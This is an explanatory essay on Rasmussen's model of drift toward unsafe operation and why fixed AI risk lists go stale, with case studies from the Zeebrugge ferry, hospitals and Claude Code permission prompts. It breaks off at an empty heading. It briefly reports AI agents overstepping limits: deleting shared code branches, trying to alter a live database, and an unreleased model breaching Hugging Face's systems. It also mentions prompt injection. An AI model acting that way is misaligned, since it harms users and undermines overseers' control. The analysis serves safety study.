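# Drift toward the boundary of safe operation and why fixed AI risk lists go stale

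## Rasmussen's model of drift and the argument against fixed risk lists

In safety research, drift is a system's gradual movement toward unsafe operation through many small adaptations, each reasonable to the person who makes it. The engineer Jens Rasmussen set out an influential model of drift in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), after several decades of research on industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. His examples were ferries, chemical plants and nuclear power stations. Researchers have since applied the model to artificial intelligence. It is most relevant to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, including tasks their developers did not plan for.

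Companies and governments control the risks of such models largely through risk lists. A risk list is a written list of hazards, dangerous capabilities or regulated uses that decides what gets assessed and controlled. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists three "Tracked Categories" of ability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable to be listed. The categories have capability thresholds, High and Critical, at which the company says stronger safeguards are needed. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classes a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown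 flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Nobody has a duty under a fixed risk list to test for what it leaves out, so the list's age matters. The list changes only at scheduled reviews. Between reviews it may go stale, meaning that it omits a hazard now present or that its entries rest on conditions that no longer hold. If organisations drift in the way Rasmussen described, fixed lists for AI should go stale often, and in a dangerous direction. Seven cases, from a ferry disaster to the lists in EU law, provide evidence on whether they do.

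### Three boundaries and two pressures

Instructions never fully determine how people do a job. An instructor writes a rule for one task in isolation, but a worker has several tasks running at once and must choose the order, the timing and the tools. People therefore almost never follow rules to the letter, and civil servants who want to strike without walking out can do so by following them exactly. Rasmussen concluded that it is of little use to study accidents as departures from the rules, because people depart from the rules all the time, and that researchers should instead study what guides people's choices where the rules leave options open.

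Rasmussen's model treats all the possible ways of running an operation as points on a map, enclosed by three boundaries. Past the boundary of economic failure, the operation costs more than the organisation can afford. Past the boundary of unacceptable workload, it demands more than the staff can give. Past the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, also called the boundary of safe operation, ordinary variation in how people run the system can cause an accident.

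Two gradients affect how people work inside this area. A gradient is a steady pressure that makes movement in one direction more likely than in others. Managers supply a cost gradient, which pushes practice away from economic failure. Staff discover an effort gradient as they find easier ways to get the same result. Both gradients push practice away from the cost and workload boundaries and toward the boundary of safe operation on the opposite side, even if nobody wants less safety.

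Local conditions change from day to day and people try things out, so practice wanders in all directions. Rasmussen compared this to the "Brownian movements" of the molecules of a gas. Over many changes, a slight but steady pressure can still outweigh the random movement. Suppose that each change in practice goes one unit forward or back at random, and that pressure adds a tenth of a unit toward the boundary every time. After 100 changes, pressure has moved practice 10 units, but the random part is typically about 10 units as well, so an observer could hardly tell drift from noise. After 10,000 changes, pressure has moved practice 1,000 units, and the random part is typically about 100. These numbers are only an illustration. Rasmussen's own model is a diagram without units, and he predicted no speed, only that migration toward the boundary is very likely.

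Organisations counter this drift with safety campaigns. A campaign creates a counter-gradient that holds practice at a perceived boundary, some margin short of the real one. But it works only while it continues, and the pressures to reduce cost and effort are constant, so in Rasmussen's view the struggle for a good safety culture never ends.

### Why the movement stays hidden

Dangerous industries usually practise defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself cause an accident. Rasmussen saw that this arrangement can hide the loss of a safeguard. If a worker bypasses one while the others hold, no accident follows. The worker saves some time, the supervisor sees normal output, and neither gets any sign that the system has one fewer safeguard. Somebody in another department may then bypass another. How far any one person can safely go therefore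 depends on what other people have already done to the remaining safeguards, which that person usually cannot see.

Under steady cost pressure, the layers of defence therefore tend to decay together, until a normal variation in somebody's behaviour triggers an accident. Investigators then find a broken rule close to the event and name it as the cause, although according to the model another act would soon have triggered the accident anyway. Rasmussen interpreted the court reports on several disasters this way, including the 1987 ferry capsizing at Zeebrugge, though it is debatable how well those reports support the model.

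AI developers also rely on defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, uses the term for a series of measures that runs from sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) during research to monitoring and blocking after release. The analogy with a ferry is imperfect because software can record every time one layer fails and another catches the failure, giving a developer a chance to see what a ship's officer could not. These records help only if somebody reads them and has the authority to act on them.

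Another source of blindness is that the levels of a society change at different speeds. Technology changes fastest, at the level where people do the work. Management structures change more slowly, and Rasmussen reported an even longer lag in legislation and regulation. Rules made at the top can fit the work reasonably well when technology is stable, but during rapid change each level writes rules for a way of working that the level below no longer uses.

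### Feedback and visible boundaries

Rasmussen described the alternative using a distinction from control engineering. In open-loop control, a planner makes a forecast, issues a plan and uses the accumulated results to revise the planning model at the end of the period. Older factory planning worked this way and could cope only with disturbances the planners had foreseen. In closed-loop control, current measurements guide the next action, as when a factory produces to customers' current orders. The weak point of closed-loop control is measurement: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

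A fixed risk list is open-loop, meaning that feedback doesn't correct it. Even a company that intends to learn can respond to feedback only at set times. The technology company G42, for example, plans to decide whether to monitor further dangerous capabilities during the regular review of its safety framework, taking near misses and expert advice into account. A near miss would therefore be considered at the review rather than when it happened. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42 25% for how it incorporates new risks found after deployment. It recommended that discovering a new kind of risk, or a change in the risk profile, should itself trigger fresh analysis of the capabilities that might be affected.

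Rasmussen considered several remedies. The obvious one is to widen the safety margin, but people adapt to the wider margin and use it up; he cited studies of drivers whose behaviour offset the benefit of anti-lock brakes. Campaigns have the weakness already described. He thought the most promising remedy was to identify the boundaries of safe operation explicitly, make them visible to the people doing the work, and let those people practise coping near them. He thought this could also make work more efficient, because running close to a known limit may be safer than keeping a large margin that erodes unpredictably. Rasmussen (1989), in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, had already called for such visible indicators, arguing that competition forces managers to adapt continually.

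The remedy works only if somebody can find the boundary. For nuclear and chemical plants, engineers can calculate many of the preconditions of safe operation in advance, and Rasmussen wanted them to state those preconditions openly so that operators would monitor them. For less structured kinds of work, he called the identification of boundaries "still a research issue". General-purpose AI seems much closer to this second case because its uses are open-ended. Yet OpenAI's criteria select harms that are severe and may be irremediable, so it would be unacceptable to locate the boundary by having accidents. Because the boundary is unclear and must not be found by trial and error, the stated assumptions behind a risk list matter more than they would for an ordinary workplace hazard.

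### How the model reached AI

Ideas about migration in industrial accidents reached AI largely through Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, restated migration in a form that fits written documents. Engineers assure the safety of a design based on assumptions about equipment, operators, managers and surroundings. Migration is movement into states where those assumptions no longer hold. For example, operators start to take shortcuts, or the airspace becomes more crowded than the designers of an air traffic system expected.

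This makes it possible to look for drift. Leveson defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety assumption has broken or become dangerously weak. For changes that planners can foresee, such as new construction, they set signposts in advance and prepare a response to each. To catch changes nobody foresaw, risk managers must keep checking whether the assumptions still hold. Leveson also advises against ranking assumptions by estimated probability, because such estimates have failed badly in the past. Any assumption that could plausibly fail during the life of the system belongs in the programme. Collecting a lot of data does not replace knowing which assumption each figure tests. NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month on the Space Shuttle before the loss of *Columbia*, and none of them helped predict it.

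Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies this work to AI in seven lessons taken from Leveson. The sixth is that systems tend to migrate toward states of higher risk, that this migration is predictable, and that good design can prevent it or leading indicators can detect it. Dobbe traces the lesson to Rasmussen, who was slightly more cautious about prediction. Dobbe recommends audits, investigations of accidents and anomalies, and reporting systems, whose findings should be used to revise the hazard analysis and the division of responsibilities. Dobbe also warns that people may behave differently when they expect an audit, and that they do not report problems if they fear the report will count against them.

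Dobbe's examples are a predictive policing tool, self-driving cars and a Dutch fraud-detection system, with only a paragraph on language models. More recent work deals with the companies that build general-purpose AI. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three system-safety methods to a generic AI company. One hazard they list is that safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are predisposed to drift toward failure. None of these works is chiefly about risk lists, but Leveson's emphasis on assumptions applies to such lists because every entry rests on assumptions.

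### The argument about AI

Put together, the case against fixed risk lists runs as follows.

1. Every entry on a risk list rests on assumptions about what a model can do, what people use it for, what it may do without permission, and what software and safeguards surround it.
2. For general-purpose AI, these conditions keep changing after the entry takes effect.
3. Pressure to save cost and effort pushes many of the changes toward the boundary of safe operation, and layered safeguards hide the movement.
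4. Some of the changes break an entry's assumptions, or produce a hazard that has no entry, before the next scheduled review.
5. A fixed risk list does not change before that review.
6. Therefore a fixed risk list for general-purpose AI will be stale for some of the time, and its errors will tend to lie on the unsafe side.

Premise 2, that conditions keep changing, is widely accepted. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that relatively simple measures can significantly improve a system's performance without expensive retraining. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a deployed system may acquire new tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. According to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), using AI in new social settings also changes how people behave with it, and the harms shift in ways that are hard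 to predict. These observations show that conditions change but not how fast, and premise 4 is a claim about speed. If conditions took five years to change, a yearly review would be enough to keep a list current.

Premise 3, the pressure to save cost or effort, comes from Rasmussen. The argument does not need it to show that lists go stale, because any change can make them stale, including plain technical progress. The pressure makes stale entries tend to be too lax. Without it, one would expect them to be too strict about as often, and a stale list would be mainly a nuisance. An outdated list is not in itself evidence of drift, since a model may simply have improved, or somebody may have knowingly made a single large decision. To show drift, one needs signs of many small adaptations and of a steady saving in cost or effort behind them.

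The argument is against relying only on scheduled reviews to keep risk lists current, not against having lists. A list commits an organisation to check certain things even when checking is inconvenient, so it acts as a kind of counter-gradient, a pressure against drift toward the boundary.

### Three ways a list goes stale

The system can move toward the boundary of safe operation even if the model stays the same, as people give it more access, check its work less, or use it for more consequential jobs. Boeing's 737 MAX offers a parallel from aviation. Barkett and colleagues recount how its flight-control software, MCAS, began as a minor system meant to act only in rare situations. During development, its authority grew and it came to depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed and judged acceptable, yet two aircraft crashed.

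The boundary of safe operation can move even when practice stays the same. A sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, even if nobody has loosened its settings. The boundary also moves when attackers improve. Rasmussen's diagram does not represent this well because it shows practice drifting within a fixed boundary, and for AI a moving boundary may matter as much as drift. Watching staff behavior would not reveal the shift; detecting it requires retesting the model and the safeguards.

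Finally, the pressures that move practice can also loosen the list. Leveson describes an example from the pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, where a release of toxic gas in 1984 became one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The plant was losing money, and the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool was turned off, most likely to save money. The high-temperature alarm would then have sounded all the time, so somebody raised its threshold, which removed the early warning. Barkett and colleagues see a comparable risk in AI companies, which define, conduct and enforce their own evaluations. They claim that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure, because the pressure operates through those same processes. The claim rests mainly on analogy with *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the 737 MAX, which they chose because investigators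 had documented these disasters thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases can establish how the dynamics work but not how often they end in failure.

More frequent reviews help when the system or the boundary has moved, provided the reviewers measure the right things. They do little to stop people from loosening a list, and may make it easier, because each review gives them a chance to raise the alarm threshold.

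### Categories and what lies beneath them

Defenders of lists can fairly reply that a well-made list has broad headings, and that broad headings last. Cybersecurity was one of the four categories that OpenAI tracked in the first version of its framework, in December 2023, and one of the three in the April 2025 version. The list therefore already covered the risk when the company found in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that Astra was the first of the company's models to meet that threshold. The response was also triggered by an evaluation rather than a calendar date. Within a day of reaching its preliminary conclusion, OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, and that it had added monitoring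 to every use of the model as an agent, meaning a system that uses tools to take actions over several steps.

The "cybersecurity" heading needed no revision, but the rules for what to do once a model crossed a critical threshold evidently did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said on August 18 it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023, because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it had envisioned. Another unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

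The reply therefore succeeds against the crude version of the argument, in which whole kinds of danger keep appearing that are not on any list. It is weaker against the version about thresholds, assumptions and safeguards. Broad headings last partly because they commit nobody to much. A tester cannot tell from the heading "cybersecurity" what to measure or how strong a sandbox must be. Some headings also do not last. Persuasion was a tracked category in 2023 and no longer is, while harmful manipulation appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document the company wrote to meet its legal obligations.

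### How long an entry can be stale

A small calculation shows what the dispute over speed comes down to. It is this report's own illustration and does not come from Rasmussen or the other works discussed here. Take one entry and the assumption beneath it. Let *m* be the margin, the distance conditions can move from where they stood at the last review before the assumption fails, and let *r* be the rate at which they move. The assumption then fails after a time *m/r*. Let *T* be the review interval and *L* the time it takes to carry out a revision and bring it into force. The corrected entry arrives at *T + L*, so the old one can be stale for up to

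*T + L − m/r*

and if the result is zero or less, the correction comes in time.

Suppose an entry holds as long as a model can work on its own for no more than eight hours. At the review, the model can work alone for five hours, and that time grows by half an hour a month, so the margin of three hours lasts six months. If the company reviews the list yearly and takes three months to revise it, the entry can be stale for 12 + 3 − 6 = 9 months. If the model's ability grows twice as fast, the entry can be stale for 12 months. At the original growth rate, reviewing the list every six months reduces this to 3 months.

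The formula makes the list look more current than it is, for two reasons. First, it assumes steady movement, but a new model can use up the whole margin in a day. If that happens just after a review, the entry is stale for nearly all of *T + L*. Second, it assumes that reviewers restore every entry's margin at each review. If they revise only the entries that no longer hold, an entry that narrowly passes may fail a week later and wait almost a full cycle for correction.

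A review trigger, an event or measurement that requires a review before the scheduled date, removes *T* from the sum. If the trigger goes off while a margin *s* remains, and staff need a time *d* to notice and respond, the entry is stale for at most *d + L − s/r*. In the example, if staff respond immediately, a trigger at six and a half hours of independent work leaves exactly the three months needed for the revision. The remaining problem is *L*, the time a revision takes. Rasmussen estimated that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules, which was one reason for the turn to general duties in law. Triggers and frequent reviews achieve little when revision takes that long.

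The calculation cannot show whether the list itself has been loosened. If someone raises the limit in the example from eight hours to twelve, *m* grows from three hours to seven. The margin then lasts 14 months and the entry is stale for at most one month, even though neither the model nor anything around it has changed.

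## The Zeebrugge ferry disaster and the evidence for drift

On the evening of 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with her bow doors open. As she gathered speed, water came in and spread over the vehicle deck, which ran most of the length of the ship without a dividing wall. The water collected on one side, and she capsized within minutes of leaving the harbour. The British government's page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193. The formal investigation, led by Mr Justice Sheen, had confirmed 188 deaths by the time it published its report that September.

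Rasmussen cited four disasters as evidence that organisations migrate toward accidents: Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. For Zeebrugge he also drew a diagram of the separate decisions behind the accident, which lets readers check his model against the details.

### The decisions behind the open doors

The inquiry found that the assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer had to make sure somebody closed them, but he also had orders to be on the bridge before departure. He left the vehicle deck believing the assistant bosun was there. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge. Under the company's standing orders, captains were to assume the ship was ready for sea unless they heard of a problem.

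Rasmussen's diagram goes much further back, to six groups of decisions: vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and the running of the ship. Some of these decisions reduced the ship's stability. The shipyard added equipment to the design, which made the ship heavier. Truck companies routinely sent overloaded vehicles, so the officers did not know the ship's true weight. Passenger staff sometimes let too many people on board.

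Other decisions changed how the ship docked and departed. The *Herald* was built for the Dover–Calais route, where the berths had ramps for both vehicle decks. Managers transferred her to Zeebrugge, which had a single ramp that could not reach the upper deck at the highest tides, so the crew had to fill ballast tanks in the bow to lower the deck to the ramp. Emptying the tanks was slow and the timetable was tight, so she sailed with her bow low and the open doorway closer to the water. The company also put fewer deck officers on this longer crossing, which made it harder for the chief officer to stay with the doors until they were shut. Managers at Zeebrugge had also been pressing the ships' officers to leave early.

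Not every factor in the diagram contributed to the capsizing. The *Herald* was carrying about 460 passengers, well below its limit, so overcrowding was not a cause. The diagram is better understood as a map of the ways such a ship might capsize, including the way the *Herald* did.

It also shows why the people involved did not see the danger. Those who set the timetable did not have to think about the ballast pumps, and those who designed the berth had no say over how many officers the company employed. According to Rasmussen, people in separate departments "will not see the wood for the trees" while busy with daily operations. Experience could also mislead them. In October 1983 a sister ship, the *Pride of Free Enterprise*, had left Dover with its doors open after the assistant bosun fell asleep, and the ship came to no harm. The danger of an open door depended on the ship's speed, trim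 and loading, which other people partly controlled.

### A hazard that people had already noticed

A remark Rasmussen made next to the diagram complicates the use of Zeebrugge as an argument against risk lists. He wrote that, for an accident analyst, the "combinatorial structure of possible accidents can easily be identified". If that is right, the hazards were not too many or too strange to write down, but this knowledge did not inform the decisions people were making every day.

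The inquiry's findings largely support him. A 1984 company instruction already made the officer in charge of loading responsible for seeing that the doors were secure. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers dismissed the idea, some of them sarcastically. The company fitted such lights to its other ships within days of the disaster. So the company in effect already had a list of hazards for the *Herald* that included "sailing with the bow doors open".

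This supports the defenders of lists, since a competent person could have named the hazard years ahead. It also shows that an entry does little by itself. The instruction about the doors assumed that the loading officer could stay on the vehicle deck until they were shut, which conflicted with the order to be on the bridge before departure. The entry was therefore stale, although it named the right hazard. A yearly review would have caught this only if the reviewers had compared the two orders or watched a departure.

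The word "easily" is somewhat doubtful, however, because Rasmussen drew the diagram after the ship had sunk. A dozen decisions that can each go one of two ways produce 4,096 combinations. An analyst working in advance has to pick out the dangerous ones, while an investigator only has to explain the one that occurred. The open door was easy to foresee, but its combination with a low bow, a slow pump and a missing officer was probably much harder.

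The law changed only after the disaster, which killed 193 people, had triggered a review. In April 1990 the transport secretary told Parliament that the government had followed up the inquiry's recommendations with the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 and eight sets of statutory instruments (Hansard, 1990).

### A hospital with no spare beds

In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) applied the model to hospitals. The title is nuclear power slang for a steam boiler filling completely with water. A boiler is manageable only while it holds both steam and water, and its behavior changes suddenly once it fills. Cook and Rasmussen argue that something similar happens when every bed in a hospital is full.

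Their main example comes from a large American hospital. A surgical patient could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. One of the patients there was waiting for a bed in intensive care. The patient in that bed was well enough to move to an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was still occupied by a patient who was ready to go home and waiting for a relative to pick them up. The hospital stayed in this condition for about five weeks.

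In another case, staff cancelled an operation after the patient was already under anaesthetic. They had expected an intensive care bed to come free, but the patient due to leave it had got worse. Starting operations before a bed was free had become routine. This looks very much like drift, because the habit saved time and usually worked, but it removed a safety margin and nobody noticed the loss until they needed it.

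Cook and Rasmussen also add to the model an explanation of how an organisation's sense of the limit moves. In their account, organisations keep to a "marginal boundary", a working limit some way short of the real one. People sometimes cross it on purpose or by mistake, usually without an accident. After enough harmless crossings, the organisation treats the new position as normal, so the working limit gradually moves outward. A painful and well-publicised accident moves it back inward in one step, much as British ferry law tightened after 1987.

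The other addition is that safety also depends on the size of an organisation's movements. An organisation that changes its practice only in small steps can be fairly safe close to the boundary, but sudden jumps can endanger one that works further away. Jumps are more likely in a full hospital because no unit can absorb another's problems. Drift may therefore use up a system's slack over years, after which the system can cross the boundary within hours.

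The hospital cases have one clear advantage over the ferry as evidence, because they did not come from the investigation of a disaster. But they are anecdotes, and Cook and Rasmussen did not track any hospital's position over time. They observed that few research results of this kind existed.

### What simulations can show

*Going solid* left the model as a set of diagrams. Morrison and Wears (2021) turned it into a computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*. Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*, describe how the simulation works. It represents an organisation's practice as a point on a single vertical scale, where higher means safer. Pressure for safety pushes the point up and pressure for efficiency pushes it down. Morrison and Wears combined Rasmussen's cost and workload boundaries into one.

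Two feedback loops produce the drift. In the first, when practice dips below the marginal boundary and no accident follows, that boundary moves down, which weakens the pressure for safety and lets practice sink further. In the second, once an organisation has worked more cheaply without an accident, managers come to expect it, and the pressure for efficiency grows. With these loops, the simulation reproduced the behaviour that Rasmussen and others had described, including periods of what Morrison and Wears call "flirting with the margin".

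Nizar and colleagues adapted the simulation to shipping companies, whose managers work ashore and may not hear about the shortcuts crews take at sea. They made workload a separate pressure and compared managers who saw only part of what crews were doing with managers who saw all of it. They ran each version 100 times for each of four periods.

| Simulated period | Accidents when managers see part of actual practice | Accidents when managers see all of it | Reduction |
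|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.26 | 35% |
| 4 years | 3.12 | 1.84 | 41% |
| 10 years | 8.56 | 4.99 | 42% |
| 15 years | 13.10 | 7.79 | 41% |

Subtracting the averages from one another gives a rough idea of when the accidents happen. With partly informed managers, the simulated company has 0.4 accidents in the first year and about 0.9 a year from then through the fifteenth, so it gets worse quickly and then stays at that level. With fully informed managers, who know what crews really do, the later rate is a little over 0.5 a year. That knowledge helps a great deal in the simulation, but it does not keep the company away from the boundary.

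None of these numbers describes a real fleet. The units are arbitrary, and Nizar and colleagues say that they based the variables on theory and assumption and tested the model only with extreme scenarios. A more basic limit is that the programmers put in the loops that cause drift, so drift in the output cannot confirm that ferry companies or hospitals contain such loops. A simulation can show that Rasmussen's account is coherent, meaning that the pressures he named are enough to produce the pattern he described. That is worth knowing about a theory that began as a sketch, but someone could also write a coherent simulation of a company that learns from its near misses and becomes safer every year.

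### An attempt at measurement

Finding out what real systems do requires measuring them, but Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, points out that Rasmussen's diagram does not specify what to measure or where the boundaries are. Krasnovsky's proposal is for software, and its test case is the retry, in which a program repeats a failed request to another program. Retries let some requests succeed but add work for the whole system, so engineers limit them.

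Krasnovsky recorded eight runs of a demonstration system with deliberately introduced faults. The retries were useful locally, since 667 requests succeeded only at the third attempt. In two of the runs, retries at one point made up 16.67% of attempts, under a limit of 50%. The share had just fallen to that level in one run and just risen to it in the other, so they could not have been told apart from a single reading. Krasnovsky then lowered the limit to 20% for the run in which the share was rising. The margin shrank from about 33 percentage points to about 3, although the system's behaviour had not changed.

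The current distance to a limit is not enough to establish drift, because it does not show which way the system is moving. Even if the distance is shrinking, either practice or the limit may have moved. Krasnovsky's method can distinguish the two because it records them separately. It does not measure drift in Rasmussen's full sense, because it leaves out the organisational pressures. An administrator had also declared the limits, and Krasnovsky has not yet shown that crossing them makes a service fail.

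### Objections to the model

All four of Rasmussen's cases were disasters, so they can't show whether shortcuts are just as common when no accident follows. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a critical introduction to the subject, quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's objection that "maintaining safety outcomes may be preceded by as many procedural deviations as accidents are". If investigators found shortcuts on nine out of ten ferries that sink, and would also find them on nine out of ten ferries that don't, the shortcuts would not help them identify which ferry is in danger. In 1983, for example, the crew of the *Pride of Free Enterprise* made the same mistake as the *Herald*'s crew, and nobody was hurt.

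*Rasmussen and practical drift* replies that broken procedures are only one part of drift, which also includes changes in priorities and in how people perceive risk. This fits Rasmussen's view of rules but makes the theory harder to refute, because an investigator can nearly always find that somebody's priorities changed. A better answer would be to follow several organisations from a date chosen in advance, including the ones that stay safe. Rasmussen did not have such evidence. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) says that he "observed" a natural tendency to drift, but the support he cited for drift in whole organisations was court reports on accidents.

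A related problem is that people who know an accident happened tend to see unrelated decisions as steps toward it. Rasmussen was alert to this in other investigators' work, yet in his own diagram all the arrows lead to the capsizing. Documents written before the accident, such as the captains' requests for a warning light, offer some protection because hindsight did not create them. Hindsight may still have affected which of the company's many memos people later thought important.

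Cook and Rasmussen concede of the boundary that in practice "only accidents provide unambiguous information about its position". If so, a claim that an organisation is close to the boundary cannot be checked before an accident and is trivially true after one. The problem is smaller for a ferry, because a naval architect can calculate how much water the vehicle deck will take before the ship rolls over. Nobody can do this calculation for a crowded hospital, so a declared limit has to stand in for the real one, as it does in Krasnovsky's work, and how well the two match is an open question.

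Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, disagrees about the direction of drift. He thinks variation in how people work is normally "a drift to success", in which they gradually learn to handle uncertainty. Some evidence supports him. Nizar and colleagues note that maritime accidents are becoming less frequent, which we would not expect if every shipping company were drifting toward the boundary. Cook and Rasmussen themselves describe "high reliability" organisations, which keep their margins fairly steady and share an accurate picture of where they stand. Their examples are American commercial aviation and nuclear power, both heavily regulated.

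The model allows for counter-pressures, and regulation seems to be one. But this makes drift a conditional claim, that organisations move toward the boundary when the pressures of cost and effort outweigh the counter-pressures. Unless someone can tell independently which side is stronger, the model fits a company that gets safer as well as it fits one that gets more dangerous.

### What would count against drift

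Drift is a real explanation only if some possible findings would contradict it. The clearest would be a single decision by someone who knew the risk. *Rasmussen and practical drift* cites the 2012 wreck of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, which killed 32 people, as an example of drift. The captain had steered close to an Italian island to salute it, and a criminal suit alleged that the company's directors had promoted such salutes as marketing. If they did, the company chose the practice, and calling it drift obscures that choice.

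It also counts against drift if practice has stayed the same while the boundary moved, or if the changes go back and forth and cancel out. A short record is often not enough to tell whether there is drift. With the earlier illustration's pressure of a tenth of a unit per change, it takes 400 changes for the drift to reach twice the typical random movement. With a pressure of half a unit, it takes 16. Strong pressure should therefore be visible fairly early, and if many changes show no direction, the pressure is probably weak.

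The best way to test whether pressure causes drift is to change the pressure. If a company relaxes its timetable and shortcuts keep spreading as fast as before, the timetable was not driving them. Such experiments are rare, so investigators usually have to rely on weaker evidence: several changes made at different times, a net movement toward danger measured from a fixed starting point, and signs that each change saved money or effort for people who were not considering the combined effect.

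Zeebrugge meets this standard in part. The early departures, the bow-down trim and the smaller number of officers all saved time or money, and different people made these choices without a view of the whole. The transfer from the Calais route fits less well, since it changed several conditions at once. The managers' refusal to fit warning lights fits worst, because captains had described the hazard to them and the lights were cheap. Sheen's explanation was that a "disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom, which is a charge of neglect, not an account of reasonable adaptations. There is also no series of observations from before the accident, and the known incidents are too few to show whether sailing with open doors was becoming more common by 1987 or whether the company had been running the same risk for years.

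## Permission prompts in a coding agent

Software can keep the kind of running count that the ferries lacked. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two sets of figures on how people supervise Claude Code, a coding agent that reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. The figures come from ordinary use, so they show people moving away from a safeguard as it happened.

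### What the prompts were for

A permission prompt pauses an agent before an action until the user allows or refuses it. Claude Code could at first read files freely but needed approval to change a file or run almost any command (Anthropic, *Beyond permission prompts*, 2025).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes four kinds of failure. An agent may be overeager and do more than the user wanted, or it may misjudge what an action will affect. Instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page may hijack it, which is known as prompt injection. It could also pursue a goal of its own, although Anthropic said in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. A user who reads the permission prompt can stop any of these failures without knowing the cause. The company's internal incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared branches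 of code, and another that tried to alter a live database.

The permission prompts depended on users reading each command and judging its risk. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the typical user was a developer who could do this. But approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, appeared within weeks.

Permission prompts are a clear example of the effort gradient. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one programmer said that approving each request defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Claude Code users can avoid prompts in several ways, such as writing an allow-rule, a standing instruction to run some kind of command without asking, or starting a session in a mode that bypasses nearly all prompts. Each choice saves effort immediately, but *Reframing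 LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that always-allow choices "silently widen the trusted surface".

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the interface other companies use to build Claude into their products. The Claude Code data covered whole sessions and showed whether the user had switched on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking for permission. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time. The share rose gradually with experience and passed 40% by 750 sessions.

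This looks like drift because the change is gradual, goes in one direction and saves effort. But prompts were on by default, so new users started at the cautious end, and part of the rise may be people setting up the tool the way they had always wanted it. The people who reached 750 sessions were also unusually heavy users. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so they had averaged about five sessions a day by the time of publication, and they may have been more willing from the start to let an agent run alone. Separating a change in habits from a change in who is still using the tool would require following the same people from their first session.

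Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy, from approving each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Users' reasons for interrupting the agent make interruption a doubtful substitute for permission prompts. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The next three reasons were that users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. A correction may sometimes prevent harm, but none of the five reasons is specifically about stopping a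 dangerous action.

Interruptions are also rare compared with the number of actions the agent takes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each user instruction set off about ten actions on average. An experienced user who interrupts one turn in eleven would step in about once every 110 actions. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different samples. A user who watches closely and sees nothing wrong also has no reason to interrupt. Unlike a permission prompt, though, an interruption may come after a deletion has already run.

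The study also measured how long the agent worked without stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A reviewer who checked only the median would have missed this change.

This growth was smooth across model releases. Better models alone would probably have caused a jump at each release, so Anthropic suggested that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product had contributed. A company that reassesses its risk list only when it releases a model would miss such a change. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter, possibly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. If so, changes in the mix of users and tasks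 may also have contributed to the earlier growth.

### Approving without looking

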